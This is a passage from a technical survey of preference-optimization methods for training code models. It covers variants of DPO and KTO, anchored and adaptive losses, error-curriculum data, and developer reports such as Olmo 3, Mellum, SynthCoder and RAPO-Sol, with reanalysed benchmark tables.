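To build the training data, a 32B model rewrote reference solutions as sets of functions and wrote tests for each function. The model being trained then received the function headers and filled in the bodies. The loss is KTO on the whole program plus a KTO term for each function that has valid tests.

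This does not fully protect correct functions in a failing program. The whole-program term still lowers the probability of every token, and the loss divides the function terms by the number of functions. Suppose one of three functions is faulty, and both kinds of term have the same β and weights. At the start of training, the net downward push on each correct function is two thirds as strong as under plain KTO, and the push on the faulty function is four thirds as strong.

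The team trained the same three models as in its rerun of Target-DPO. The table averages the same seven scores:

| Model | Start | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 40.8 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 51.1 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.6 |

The function labels added about 0.5 points to KTO on each model. The paper emphasizes relative gains on hard benchmarks, such as 11.3 percent for the 3B model on the hard part of BigCodeBench. That score rose from 11.5 to 12.8 percent, which probably means the model solved two more problems.

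An ablation on the 3B model casts doubt on whether the gain comes from locating the fault. In about 1,400 of the 11,440 training programs, the whole program passed but one of its functions failed a test. When the team ignored these conflicts, nearly all the improvement over KTO disappeared. The function tests may therefore help mainly by catching errors that the original tests missed. That benefit would come from better labels, and a developer might get some of it by adding the same tests to an ordinary whole-program method.

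The labels seem to mark real faults. The researchers took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions and replaced the failing ones with correct versions, which repaired 74.9 percent of the programs. Replacing randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9 percent, and replacing passing functions repaired only 1.2 percent. GPT-5.4 mini was a poor substitute for running the tests. It agreed with only 52.2 percent of the passing labels, and training on its judgements gave worse results.

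### Skeletons of fast programs

*SkelDPO* (Yu and Lyu, 2026) applies a similar idea to speed, using pairs in which both programs are correct. For each APPS problem, the method takes the five fastest and five slowest correct solutions. It keeps the tokens that all five programs in a group share and masks the rest, which leaves a skeleton of each program. The loss combines ordinary DPO on the full programs (weight 0.8) with DPO on the skeletons (weight 0.2).

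On Mercury, SkelDPO raised pass@1 by 1.6 to 4.3 points over whole-program DPO for all five models tested. Mercury's speed score also rose, but it appears to count failing programs as zero. Dividing it by the pass rate gives the average for passing programs alone, which fell for three of the five models. Much of the apparent gain in speed therefore came from writing more correct programs, which is surprising because SkelDPO trains only on correct ones.

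### Errors without a location

A program can fail because it uses the wrong algorithm, even when no single line is faulty. Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible, and the program always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses only two coins. A correct solution would compare different combinations and might share only the function header with the faulty one. The middle would then cover nearly the whole program, and Focused-DPO would reduce to ordinary DPO with β doubled.

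The location of even a small error depends on which repair the faulty program is compared with. If all the scores are whole numbers, inserting `cutoff -= 1` at the top of `count_passes` fixes it as well as changing the comparison sign does. With that version as the chosen program, every line of the faulty program also appears in the correct one. Focused-DPO would have an empty middle on the faulty side and Target-DPO would have no changed lines there, so neither would lower the probability of `s > cutoff`. The same happens when the mistake is an omission, such as a missing check for an empty list.

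Correct programs for the same task can also have almost no code in common. In one of Yu and Lyu's examples, the task is to find the one letter added to a shuffled copy of a string. One correct program loops through the letters and crosses them off, while another adds up the character codes in each string and subtracts one total from the other. If a failing program resembles the first and the chosen program resembles the second, comparing them doesn't show where the failing program went wrong.

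The studies mostly avoid such cases by their choice of data. Focused-DPO favours pairs with long shared openings and endings, and Target-DPO drops large edits and programs that GPT-4o could not repair. In CodeFlow's figures, about half of the programs that failed at first still failed after five repair attempts, though some of those failures may be due to bad tests. Ren and colleagues place most of their blocks inside a working solution, and STEP-KTODER supplies function headers taken from one, so the model rarely has to choose an algorithm. The STEP-KTODER paper acknowledges that hard competition problems are under-represented in its data for this reason.

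On LiveCodeBench, Focused-DPO raised the pass rate over the starting models by an average of 3.0 points on easy problems, 1.7 on medium and 1.2 on hard. This pattern fits the view that these methods mainly correct small slips, but it is weak evidence because the models solved few hard problems to begin with, and any method might gain less there. A better test, which none of these studies reports, would group a model's failures by the size of the smallest edit that repairs them and measure how many in each group disappear after training.

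## Trials of losses that adapt or add an anchor

Focused-DPO and Target-DPO protect the correct parts of a program by limiting which tokens count in the loss, so they have to locate the fault first. Other methods keep the whole program in the loss and add an anchor, a term that keeps the chosen program's probability from falling.

### An SFT term as anchor

The simplest anchor is the SFT loss on the chosen program, multiplied by a constant c:

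loss = −log σ(m) − c · log π(y_w | x)

*3D-Properties* (2024) explains that in ordinary DPO, once the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, the gradient on the chosen answer vanishes too, so the chosen answer's probability stays wherever it has fallen. The added term keeps pushing that probability up.

The strength of the SFT term depends on whether it is summed or averaged over tokens. *3D-Properties* sums it over the answer's tokens, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides that sum by the number of tokens. For a 200-token program with β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes the chosen program's log-probability up with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With c = 1, a summed SFT term adds 1, which is 20 times as much, while an averaged one adds 1/200 = 0.005, a tenth as much.

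The table shows what each loss would do to a pair of nearly identical programs, given the made-up gradients for the `range(n)` bug. It also includes DPO-Shift, described below, and uses the same units as before.

| Loss | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −3 | −18 | +15 |
| DPO with averaged SFT term | +7.1 | −7.6 | +14.7 |
| DPO with summed SFT term | +2,017 | +2,062 | −45 |
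| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | +2.2 | −11.9 | +14.1 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | +23 | +12.5 | +10.5 |

The weak anchor is enough to make the chosen program's probability rise instead of fall. The strong anchor raises the probability of both the chosen and the faulty program, because they share nearly all their tokens, and here the faulty program gains slightly more.

An anchor that starts weak becomes stronger relative to DPO's push as the margin grows, because that push shrinks with the pair's weight while c stays the same. In this example, the averaged SFT term matches DPO's upward push once the margin reaches about 3. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues more generally that a constant large enough to stop the chosen answer's probability from falling lets the SFT term dominate the update, which raises the risk of overfitting.

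The SFT anchor has had mixed results on code. CodeDPO includes one and reports gains, but Wu and colleagues found no benefit from it on pairs where SFT alone worked well. An anchor therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will still benefit from the good examples when the pairs are nearly identical.

### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 for pairs with a small edit distance. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as DPO with an extra factor that keeps log-likelihoods high in such cases. Write Δ_w and Δ_l for the changes in the chosen and rejected programs' log-probabilities since the reference model. The margin becomes

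m = β · [Δ_w − Δ_l − λ · max(0, −Δ_w)]

The last term is a penalty that stays at zero as long as the chosen program is at least as likely as under the reference model. If the program becomes less likely, the penalty grows in proportion to the drop, at a rate set by λ.

In the earlier example where the two log-probabilities fell by 2 and by 9, the DPO loss dropped from 0.693 to 0.403. With λ = 5, the DPO-Positive margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 9 − 10) = −0.3 and the loss rises to 0.854, so training would move away from that outcome. If the chosen program's log-probability had stayed the same and the rejected program's had fallen by 7, the DPO-Positive loss would be 0.403, the same as the DPO loss. The penalty applies only when the chosen program becomes less likely, so unlike an SFT term, it doesn't push the model to memorize that program. None of the code studies described so far tried DPO-Positive.

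### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the rejected answer instead. They multiply its implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

m = β · [Δ_w − f · Δ_l]

This equals f times the ordinary margin plus (1 − f) times the chosen answer's implicit reward, so DPO-Shift also has an anchor, inside the logistic function. The anchor's gradient shrinks with the rest of the pair's gradient, unlike that of an SFT term with a constant weight. The gradients on tokens that the two programs share at the beginning no longer cancel, which leaves a small gradient toward higher probability for those tokens.

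The paper's theorem compares one training step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. In the notation used earlier for gradients, and leaving out positive factors, the differences are

extra gain in the chosen log-probability: (1 − f) · (g_w · g_l)

change in the margin's growth: (1 − f) · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the first quantity is positive. The second is usually negative. With these signs, lowering f raises the chosen answer's probability but slows the growth of the margin. Using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback test set, Yang and colleagues found that the first quantity was positive for 71.4 percent of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7 percent. Pairs of programs that differ by one bug should have gradients with a strongly positive inner product, so under this theory the effect should be larger for them than for chat.

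Setting f above 1 reverses the trade-off, and with f = 1.05 Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text. Such a large effect from a 5 percent change fits the view that ordinary DPO on similar answers is already close to a damaging imbalance.

The benefits were less clear on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark in which a stronger model grades answers out of 10. DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3 8B and 6.88 with Qwen 2 7B. The best fixed factor for Llama, 0.9, scored 6.74. No fixed factor beat DPO on Qwen, but a factor that rose gradually from 0.95 to 1 scored 7.04. With f = 0.5, both models did clearly worse than with DPO.

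Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity on the chosen test answers, which is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. It was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95, which correspond to mean token probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.22. Yet removing most of the displacement did not improve chat answers as measured by MT-Bench, where the same setting tied with DPO on Qwen and scored slightly lower on Llama. DPO-Shift did win direct comparisons with DPO, but the judge rated answers partly by their closeness to a reference answer, which favours a method that raises the probability of the dataset's preferred answers. All the training and testing used chat data.

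### Which anchors remove the bad minimum

The counterexample by Yin and colleagues is another way to test these losses. Its bad policy gives a probability of only 0.2 to the chosen answer A, 0 to the rejected answer B and 0.8 to the unlabelled answer C, yet its DPO loss is zero.

That policy also has zero loss under DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift. Since B has probability zero, −Δ_l is infinite, and neither a finite penalty for A's fall nor a factor of 0.95 can offset it. Adding an SFT term excludes the policy, because the term is 1.6 there and would fall if A became more likely. DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift change the path that training takes, which may be what matters in practice, but they don't remove the theoretical defect.

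### Adaptive Preference Optimization

Yin and colleagues, whose comparison of SFT and DPO on six models appears above, proposed a mixture that sets its own balance. They call it Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO), a set of initials that other methods also use. The loss is

loss = α · DPO loss + (1 − α) · SFT loss

where α is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the program's tokens. A program whose tokens have a mean log-probability of −0.3 has α = exp(−0.3), about 0.74.

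The idea is that α is small at first, because the model gives the chosen programs low probability, and rises as those programs become more likely. Yin and colleagues write that this makes the loss approximately the SFT loss early in training and approximately the DPO loss later.

A mean token log-probability of −0.3 is plausible for a code model before any of this training, and at that value α already gives DPO almost three times the weight of the other loss. But the two losses being weighted differ greatly in size. Yin and colleagues publish no values of α, so the figures in this table are calculated from their formula, not measured. The calculations assume 200 tokens, β = 0.1, a margin of zero and α fixed within each step.

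| | SFT loss summed over tokens | SFT loss averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT loss | 60 | 0.3 |
| SFT loss × (1 − α) | 15.6 | 0.08 |
| DPO loss × α | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SFT's share of the total | 97% | 13% |
| SFT's push on the chosen program, relative to DPO's | 7 times | 1/29 |

With a summed loss, SFT dominates early, as the paper claims, but it continues to dominate until α reaches 0.95, when the two pushes become equal. With an averaged loss, DPO dominates from the start unless the geometric mean token probability is below about 0.09. So neither version moves gradually from SFT to DPO over the range where a code model is likely to be.

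The paper's formula uses the log-probability of the whole program, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that DPO sums token log-probabilities, while standard language-model training averages them. A developer who used an ordinary SFT loss in APO would therefore get the average instead of the sum. In the probe experiments, APO raised the chosen programs' probability throughout, while DPO lowered it, which indirectly suggests that the SFT term had considerable weight in those runs.

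### APO's results

On correctness, APO did no better than SFT on any model. The table gives pass@5 in percent:

| Model | SFT | APO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 14.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 27.0 | 24.8 |

APO tied on two models and lost on four, solving 44 fewer problems in total across the six test runs of 500 problems each. It averaged 15.5 percent, compared with 14.0 for DPO alone and 16.0 for SFT followed by DPO. On Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it scored below DPO alone. The abstract says that APO "consistently matches or surpasses" the existing strategies, but these results don't support that for correctness. They fit better with the paper's view that SFT is enough for correctness.

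In five of six models, APO raised the share of passing programs that were free of code smells. But the chance of getting at least one program that was both correct and free of smells fell in all six. APO seems to improve style among working programs while producing fewer of them.

Yin and colleagues expected more from it on efficiency and conciseness, where they compare it with SFT followed by DPO. Concise@5 works like Efficient@5 but counts programs that are shorter than the baseline solution.

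| Model | Efficient@5, SFT then DPO | Efficient@5, APO | Concise@5, SFT then DPO | Concise@5, APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 10.0 | 11.2 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 18.4 | 21.9 | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 18.8 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 19.0 |

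APO was ahead on five of six models for each goal, by an average of 0.9 points on efficiency and 0.6 on conciseness. The conciseness gains amount to between one and seven problems per model. With 500 problems and five attempts at each, Efficient@5 can only be a multiple of 0.2, but the reported scores include 3.1, 6.9 and 21.9. Either those runs used a different number of problems or the table contains errors. The largest gain, Magicoder's 3.5 points, depends on one of these scores.

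APO took less time than SFT followed by DPO: 260 minutes against 338 on efficiency, 231 against 398 on conciseness, and 219 against 344 on correctness. On correctness, however, SFT alone took 122 minutes, used a quarter less GPU memory and produced better models.

The paper's results do not include a mixture with a constant α, so it is hard to tell whether APO's gains on speed and length come from adapting the balance or just from training on both losses at once.

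### AP2O-Coder: choosing which errors to train on

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *AP2O-Coder*, leave the DPO loss alone and adapt the data. Their complaint is that ordinary DPO mixes all kinds of failures at random, and goes on training on errors that the model has stopped making. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes many programs for each training problem at temperature 1, and tests label them as passing or failing.
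2. A Python interpreter assigns each failing program an error type, such as SyntaxError, KeyError or WrongResult. The failures, sorted by how often each type occurs, form an "error notebook".
3. DPO works through the notebook one type at a time, pairing each failing program with a randomly drawn passing program for the same problem.
4. At intervals, the model answers a small validation set. Error types that still occur there return to the training data in proportion to their frequency, and these replayed failures make up half of the current batch of rejected programs.

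The replayed programs come from the original notebook, not from the updated model. If training has changed how the model makes index errors, it still trains on the old errors.

The default training set was small, with 384 MBPP problems for training and 90 for validation. The team compared its method with SFT, DPO, a curriculum version of DPO that moves from easy pairs to hard ones, and a version that draws new pairs from the samples during training. They tested 12 code models from three families, with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, and averaged three training runs. The table gives HumanEval pass@1 for four of them and the average of all 12, recomputed from the individual scores:

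| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Code Llama 34B | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 69.3 | 87.1 | 46.2 | 68.3 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 70.4 | 87.4 | 46.8 | 69.3 |
| DPO | 56.8 | 73.2 | 87.9 | 45.2 | 69.1 |
| Curriculum DPO | 53.3 | 73.1 | 87.2 | 46.5 | 68.8 |
| DPO with dynamic sampling | 57.1 | 71.5 | 87.6 | 44.9 | 69.0 |
| AP2O-Coder, rare errors first | 61.5 | 76.3 | 88.1 | 47.9 | 70.6 |
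| AP2O-Coder, frequent errors first | 56.5 | 71.7 | 88.9 | 49.6 | 70.3 |

DPO lowered the scores of four of the 12 models, including the largest in two of the three families. AP2O-Coder beat DPO by an average of 1.5 points when it trained on rare errors first and 1.2 points when it trained on frequent errors first. The advertised gain of "up to 3%" comes from the most favourable case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, the 7B model scored 19.0 percent with AP2O-Coder and 18.4 percent with DPO, a difference of a few problems at most.

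The best order depended on the model. Starting with rare errors worked better for the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and for Code Llama 7B, while starting with frequent errors worked better for the other eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare errors are more varied, so a weak model benefits from starting with them, while a strong one generalizes better if it sees them late in training. This rule is not very reliable. When the team trained on TACO, a larger collection of contest problems, starting with rare errors was slightly better for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The wrong order can also be worse than ordinary DPO, as it was for the two smallest Qwen models when they started with frequent errors.

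The ablation suggests that the order matters less than the replay. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 85.4 percent when trained on frequent errors first with replay, 82.1 percent without replay, and 83.5 percent with ordinary DPO, which shuffles everything. Sorting errors by type was therefore slightly harmful without replay. Fixing wrong results first made the other errors worse, and when training moved on to those, the wrong results came back until replay corrected them. The study did not test replay with shuffled data, which would show whether the notebook's order contributes anything.

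Some error types are also less specific than others. A KeyError points to a particular mistake, but WrongResult covers every program that runs and returns the wrong answer, whether from an off-by-one loop or a mistaken algorithm. WrongResult was the 7B model's most common error type on the validation set. That model failed only 19 validation problems before training, so a single program shifts the replay mixture by about five percentage points.

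### Adapting β or the margin

Other methods keep both the data and the basic form of the loss, but vary how strongly each pair counts. *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β for each batch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the rule as

β = β₀ · [1 + a · (M − M₀)]

where M is the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers in the batch, M₀ a baseline and a a constant. If β₀ = 0.1, a = 0.5 and a batch's average gap is 0.4 above the baseline, β becomes 0.12. On chat data, *β-DPO* found that adjusting each batch worked better than adjusting each pair, which seemed to give some pairs extreme values. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, reached the opposite view. Their method asks how a pair's predicted preference would respond to a slightly larger or smaller β, and adjusts that pair's β accordingly.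 They report better results than earlier methods on chatbot benchmarks.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) also uses one β per pair but fixes it before training, based on an analysis of the content of the two answers. β therefore doesn't depend on the model's progress, whereas in the other two methods, how much the model learns from a pair depends partly on its own rewards, which may be wrong.

A second group of methods sets a target margin γ, so that the loss becomes −log σ(m − γ). With γ = 1, a new pair starts with a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the weight falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 1. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) varies the target from pair to pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses margins from a separate reward model, which makes it less simple than DPO. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers the target from judgments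 of which of two preferences is stronger. One version of that method made the model better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good ones, so a model's accuracy at ranking pairs does not reliably indicate the quality of its output.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that in most DPO variants, β scales the gradient as well as the preferences. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.12 for a pair at zero margin makes the update 20 percent larger, much as a higher learning rate would. In IPO, by contrast, a smaller constant gives larger updates. Part of the benefit of an adaptive β may therefore come from adapting the learning rate.

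These methods can do less for test-labelled programs, because no choice of β or of a finite γ makes the ideal margin finite. They change how quickly training moves and which pairs influence it most, but not where the loss is lowest. They seem better suited to pairs ranked by program speed, where one program may be ten times as fast as the other in one pair and 2 percent faster in another. *β-DPO*, Lee and colleagues, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* report results for chat or general preference data, so the methods' value for code is an open question.

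### Controlling entropy

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, change how spread out the policy becomes. The KL penalty in the original objective can be split into two parts. One is the policy's entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many answers, and the other measures how unlikely the policy's answers are under the reference model. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy part by a constant α, unrelated to APO's, and the best policy becomes proportional to

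π_ref(y | x)^(1/α) · exp(r(x, y)/(αβ))

In the loss, this only requires replacing β with αβ in front of the policy's log-probabilities and leaving β in front of the reference model's.

Suppose the reference model writes one correct program ten times as often as another. Both have the same reward, so the best policy under the ordinary objective (α = 1) keeps the ratio at 10. The ratio rises to about 13 with α = 0.9 and falls to about 8 with α = 1.1, so the model's output becomes more varied as α increases.

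Omura and colleagues trained a 7B Mistral model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds. At temperature 1, entropy rose steadily with α, from 0.98 at α = 0.8 to 1.32 with ordinary DPO (α = 1) and 1.72 at α = 1.2. The average HumanEval score was 28.8 percent with DPO and 30.7 percent with α = 0.95, a gain of about three problems, but only 27.8 percent with α = 0.8. Above about 100 samples per problem, however, α = 1.1 gave the best coverage on HumanEval, while lower values did better on school mathematics.

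They attribute this to coding problems having many valid solutions, which makes variety more helpful. Changing the sampling temperature has a similar effect and requires no retraining, though a temperature above 1 made results much worse. The training pairs were about chat, so these experiments show how H-DPO affects a model's coding, but not how it behaves when trained on passing and failing programs.

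### Whether DPO makes programs less varied

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that standard DPO does not restore lost variety, because its optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. That argument applies to the ideal policy, and squeezing could make a trained policy even less varied than its reference model. The paper's method gives rare correct solutions a larger boost.

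*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference tuning made programs more alike in wording and syntax but increased what the paper calls effective semantic diversity, which counts differences in meaning only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Suppose ten samples from the original model include three working programs, all different, and ten from the tuned model include eight working programs of five kinds. The tuned model repeats itself more, but it gives the user five distinct working solutions instead of three.

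Pass@k at large k is a more direct test for code, and DPO has done better on it than its critics might expect. *SparsePO* (2024) trained StarCoder-1B on passing and failing programs for 183 MBPP problems. DPO had the highest HumanEval pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 of the preference methods compared. On MBPP, the paper's own method, which learns how much each token should count, scored 2 points above DPO at pass@100 and slightly below it at smaller k. In the AP2O-Coder experiments, curriculum DPO's results weakened at pass@5 and pass@10 on the larger DeepSeek-Coder models, while AP2O-Coder kept its gains when it trained on frequent errors first.

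Training on test-labelled pairs therefore does not always reduce variety. However, the *SparsePO* result comes from one small model and easy problems, and variety probably matters most on hard problems, where a model's first approach is often wrong.

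## What developers report about using DPO in code models

Developers often publish a technical report on how they trained a released model. If the report describes a DPO stage, the team evidently found DPO worth keeping, and the report usually gives some idea of the stage's scale. The report is weaker evidence of what DPO contributed, because teams tend to change the data along with the loss, rarely train a second model without the DPO stage, and seldom publish failed attempts. A collapse like the one on CodeContests would probably never appear in such a report, because the team would have dropped the method.

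### DPO before reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7B Think model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs in DPO and 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning, which used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The Instruct version, which answers directly, had about 260,000 preference pairs.

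Most of these pairs come from Delta Learning, a method that marks a stronger model's answer as preferred over a weaker model's. The Instruct data adds pairs that a GPT model judged. Olmo 3 uses test results only in the reinforcement-learning stage, so it is not evidence about test-labelled pairs. It does show where one team places DPO when it can also verify answers.

*Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' advice to run DPO before RLOO. This finding is about the training recipe in general, so the benefit for code could be larger or smaller. Some of the benefit may also come from the extra training data that the DPO stage adds.

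Running DPO before reinforcement learning, rather than last, may also limit the harm from likelihood displacement. The reinforcement-learning stage can raise the probability of correct programs that DPO made less likely, provided the model still generates them occasionally.

A pipeline like this takes a lot of compute once data generation is included. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 4.9 million GPU hours for generating synthetic data for Olmo 3. That total covers SFT, DPO and a filter that removed reinforcement-learning prompts the model already solved too often. The paper gives no separate figure for DPO.

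The previous generation also used DPO before reinforcement learning with verified rewards, but that later stage did not include code. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the team trained its best 7B and 13B DPO checkpoints on maths problems and on instructions with constraints that a program can check. For DPO, the team had tried learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, none above the original default.

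The Qwen coder models also appear to have been trained with DPO. In the Focused-DPO paper, Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct as the product of SFT and DPO on millions of examples. Feng and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both started from these models, so if that description is right, they measured the effect of further preference training on models that had already been through DPO. Their gains may not carry over to a model that has had only SFT.

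### Mellum: completions that are easier to use

A completion tool fills a gap at the cursor with code that must be correct, short and readable, and must appear quickly. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that JetBrains trained for its programming editors. After SFT, the model still wrote verbose code, and it sometimes filled an empty function with a line that only raises a "not implemented" error, which a compiler would accept as valid code.

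For DPO, the team sampled several completions per gap from the SFT model at different temperatures and used a language model to score them, producing good and bad examples. The team also made the prompts more realistic at this stage and cut long completions into shorter ones.

The table shows the effect on a Python model and a multilingual one. JetComplete is the company's own benchmark. Its KK score is the share of a completion's lines that come before the first one that doesn't closely match the original code. SAFIM and HumanEval-Infilling run the code, while RepoBench compares the predicted next line with the original.

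| Model | JetComplete exact match (%) | JetComplete KK score | SAFIM pass@1 (%) | HumanEval-Infilling pass@1 (%) | RepoBench exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SFT | 25.2 | 0.56 | 47.7 | 56.1 | 27.9 |
| Python, SFT then DPO | 37.2 | 0.63 | 47.5 | 56.5 | 25.4 |
| Multilingual, SFT | 30.4 | 0.63 | 52.9 | 55.9 | 28.5 |
| Multilingual, SFT then DPO | 42.7 | 0.69 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 24.4 |

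DPO raised exact match on JetComplete by 12 points for both models. On the two benchmarks that run the code, three of the four scores fell, though only one by more than a point. DPO seems to have changed the form of the completions and where they stop much more than how often they work, which is roughly what the team wanted.

RepoBench scores fell for both models. Pavlichenko and colleagues say they expected no gain there, partly because RepoBench is designed for longer contexts than Mellum supports. The context limit explains a low score but not a drop, because the SFT models had the same limit.

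The JetComplete gain may also overstate the benefit of DPO. The same internal tool created the gaps to be filled in both the benchmark and the SFT data, and the paper includes no model trained with SFT on the new, shorter completions. Exact match is a poor guide to usefulness. On multi-line completions, its agreement with human ratings was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for the KK score. The KK gains of 0.06 and 0.07 are therefore more meaningful.

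Data from live use doesn't show whether DPO helps. Completion accounted for 39 percent of users' Python code with a cloud model similar to Mellum and 25 percent with a model that runs on the user's computer. But the local model is 40 times smaller, and the study does not compare cloud models with and without DPO.

### SynthCoder: training without tests

*SynthCoder* applies SFT and then DPO to the same task, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Seed-Coder-8B-Base. The team cut a million gaps out of public code in six languages and used half for each stage. The chosen answer in each DPO pair is the original code. In 89 percent of the DPO data, the rejected answer is a sample from an SFT model. In the other 11 percent, it is the line just before or after the gap, because small models often make the mistake of copying that line.

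The team did not run the samples, because fragments of public code rarely come with tests or a working environment. It discarded samples that were nearly identical to the original, but it acknowledges in the paper that a correct completion written differently could still count as rejected.

The team set β to 0.9, nine times the original default, so a pair loses most of its influence once the log-probability gap has widened by only about 3. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA usually needs higher learning rates, which would explain the very high rate of 10⁻⁴.

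The table separates the two kinds of pairs. Pass@1 comes from 4,792 short completions with tests, and the other two columns come from 32,000 gaps in real projects.

| Model and training | Pass@1 (%) | Exact match (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base model | 84.5 | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen, SFT | 97.0 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen, DPO without copying pairs | 97.0 | 56.0 | 29.9 |
| Qwen, DPO with all pairs | 97.2 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
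| Seed, base model | 91.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| Seed, SFT | 93.0 | 52.8 | 58.7 |
| Seed, DPO without copying pairs | 93.0 | 54.7 | 37.8 |
| Seed, DPO with all pairs | 93.8 | 55.0 | 37.0 |

SFT produced nearly all of Qwen's gain in pass@1 and more than half of Seed's. Ordinary DPO pairs added nothing to pass@1 on either model, and small gains appeared only with the copying pairs. Qwen's score was already close to the ceiling, but Seed's still had room to improve.

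DPO had a clearer effect on length. Adding the copying pairs cut Qwen's average completion from 29.9 to 17.3 tokens. That would happen if about one completion in 20 had run to the 256-token limit before and no longer did. Exact match barely changed, so most of those long completions were probably wrong, but users no longer have to wait for them or delete them.

On C#, which was not in the training data, the ordinary pairs lowered the Qwen model's exact match from 62.6 to 59.3 percent, and adding the copying pairs raised it to 64.4 percent. Both kinds of pairs helped Seed. For at least one of the models, then, the choice of rejected answers can determine whether DPO helps or harms performance on unfamiliar code.

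These pairs compare human code with a model's samples, as many did in Xu and colleagues' experiments, yet neither model collapsed. The completions here were far shorter, the SFT stage used the same kind of human code, and β was much larger. Any of these might explain the difference, but the study did not vary them.

### Solidity: whole contracts that are hard to run

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, and developers write most of them in Solidity. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO-Sol*, trained models to write a complete contract from a short description. Descriptions average 62 tokens, while contracts average 1,738 tokens and 19 functions. Many contracts depend on imported files and compiler versions that the dataset lacks, so the team considered it impractical to run samples during training.

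A script makes the rejected contract by editing a copy of the reference contract. It alters about a tenth of the places that matter for security, and always at least one. It might delete the line that checks whether the caller owns the contract, so that anyone could withdraw the balance. Other edits are less serious, such as changing an argument from `calldata` to `memory`, which usually affects running costs more than behaviour.

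The team started from SFT with similar contracts added to the training prompts, then compared three kinds of edits. The table gives BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a generated contract shares with the reference.

| Training | Code Llama 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with similar contracts | 31.8 | 28.2 | 38.7 |
| + DPO, mostly harmless edits such as renaming | 31.9 | 29.2 | 37.7 |
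| + DPO, general logic errors | 32.2 | 28.5 | 39.0 |
| + DPO, Solidity-specific errors | 36.4 | 31.6 | 41.3 |

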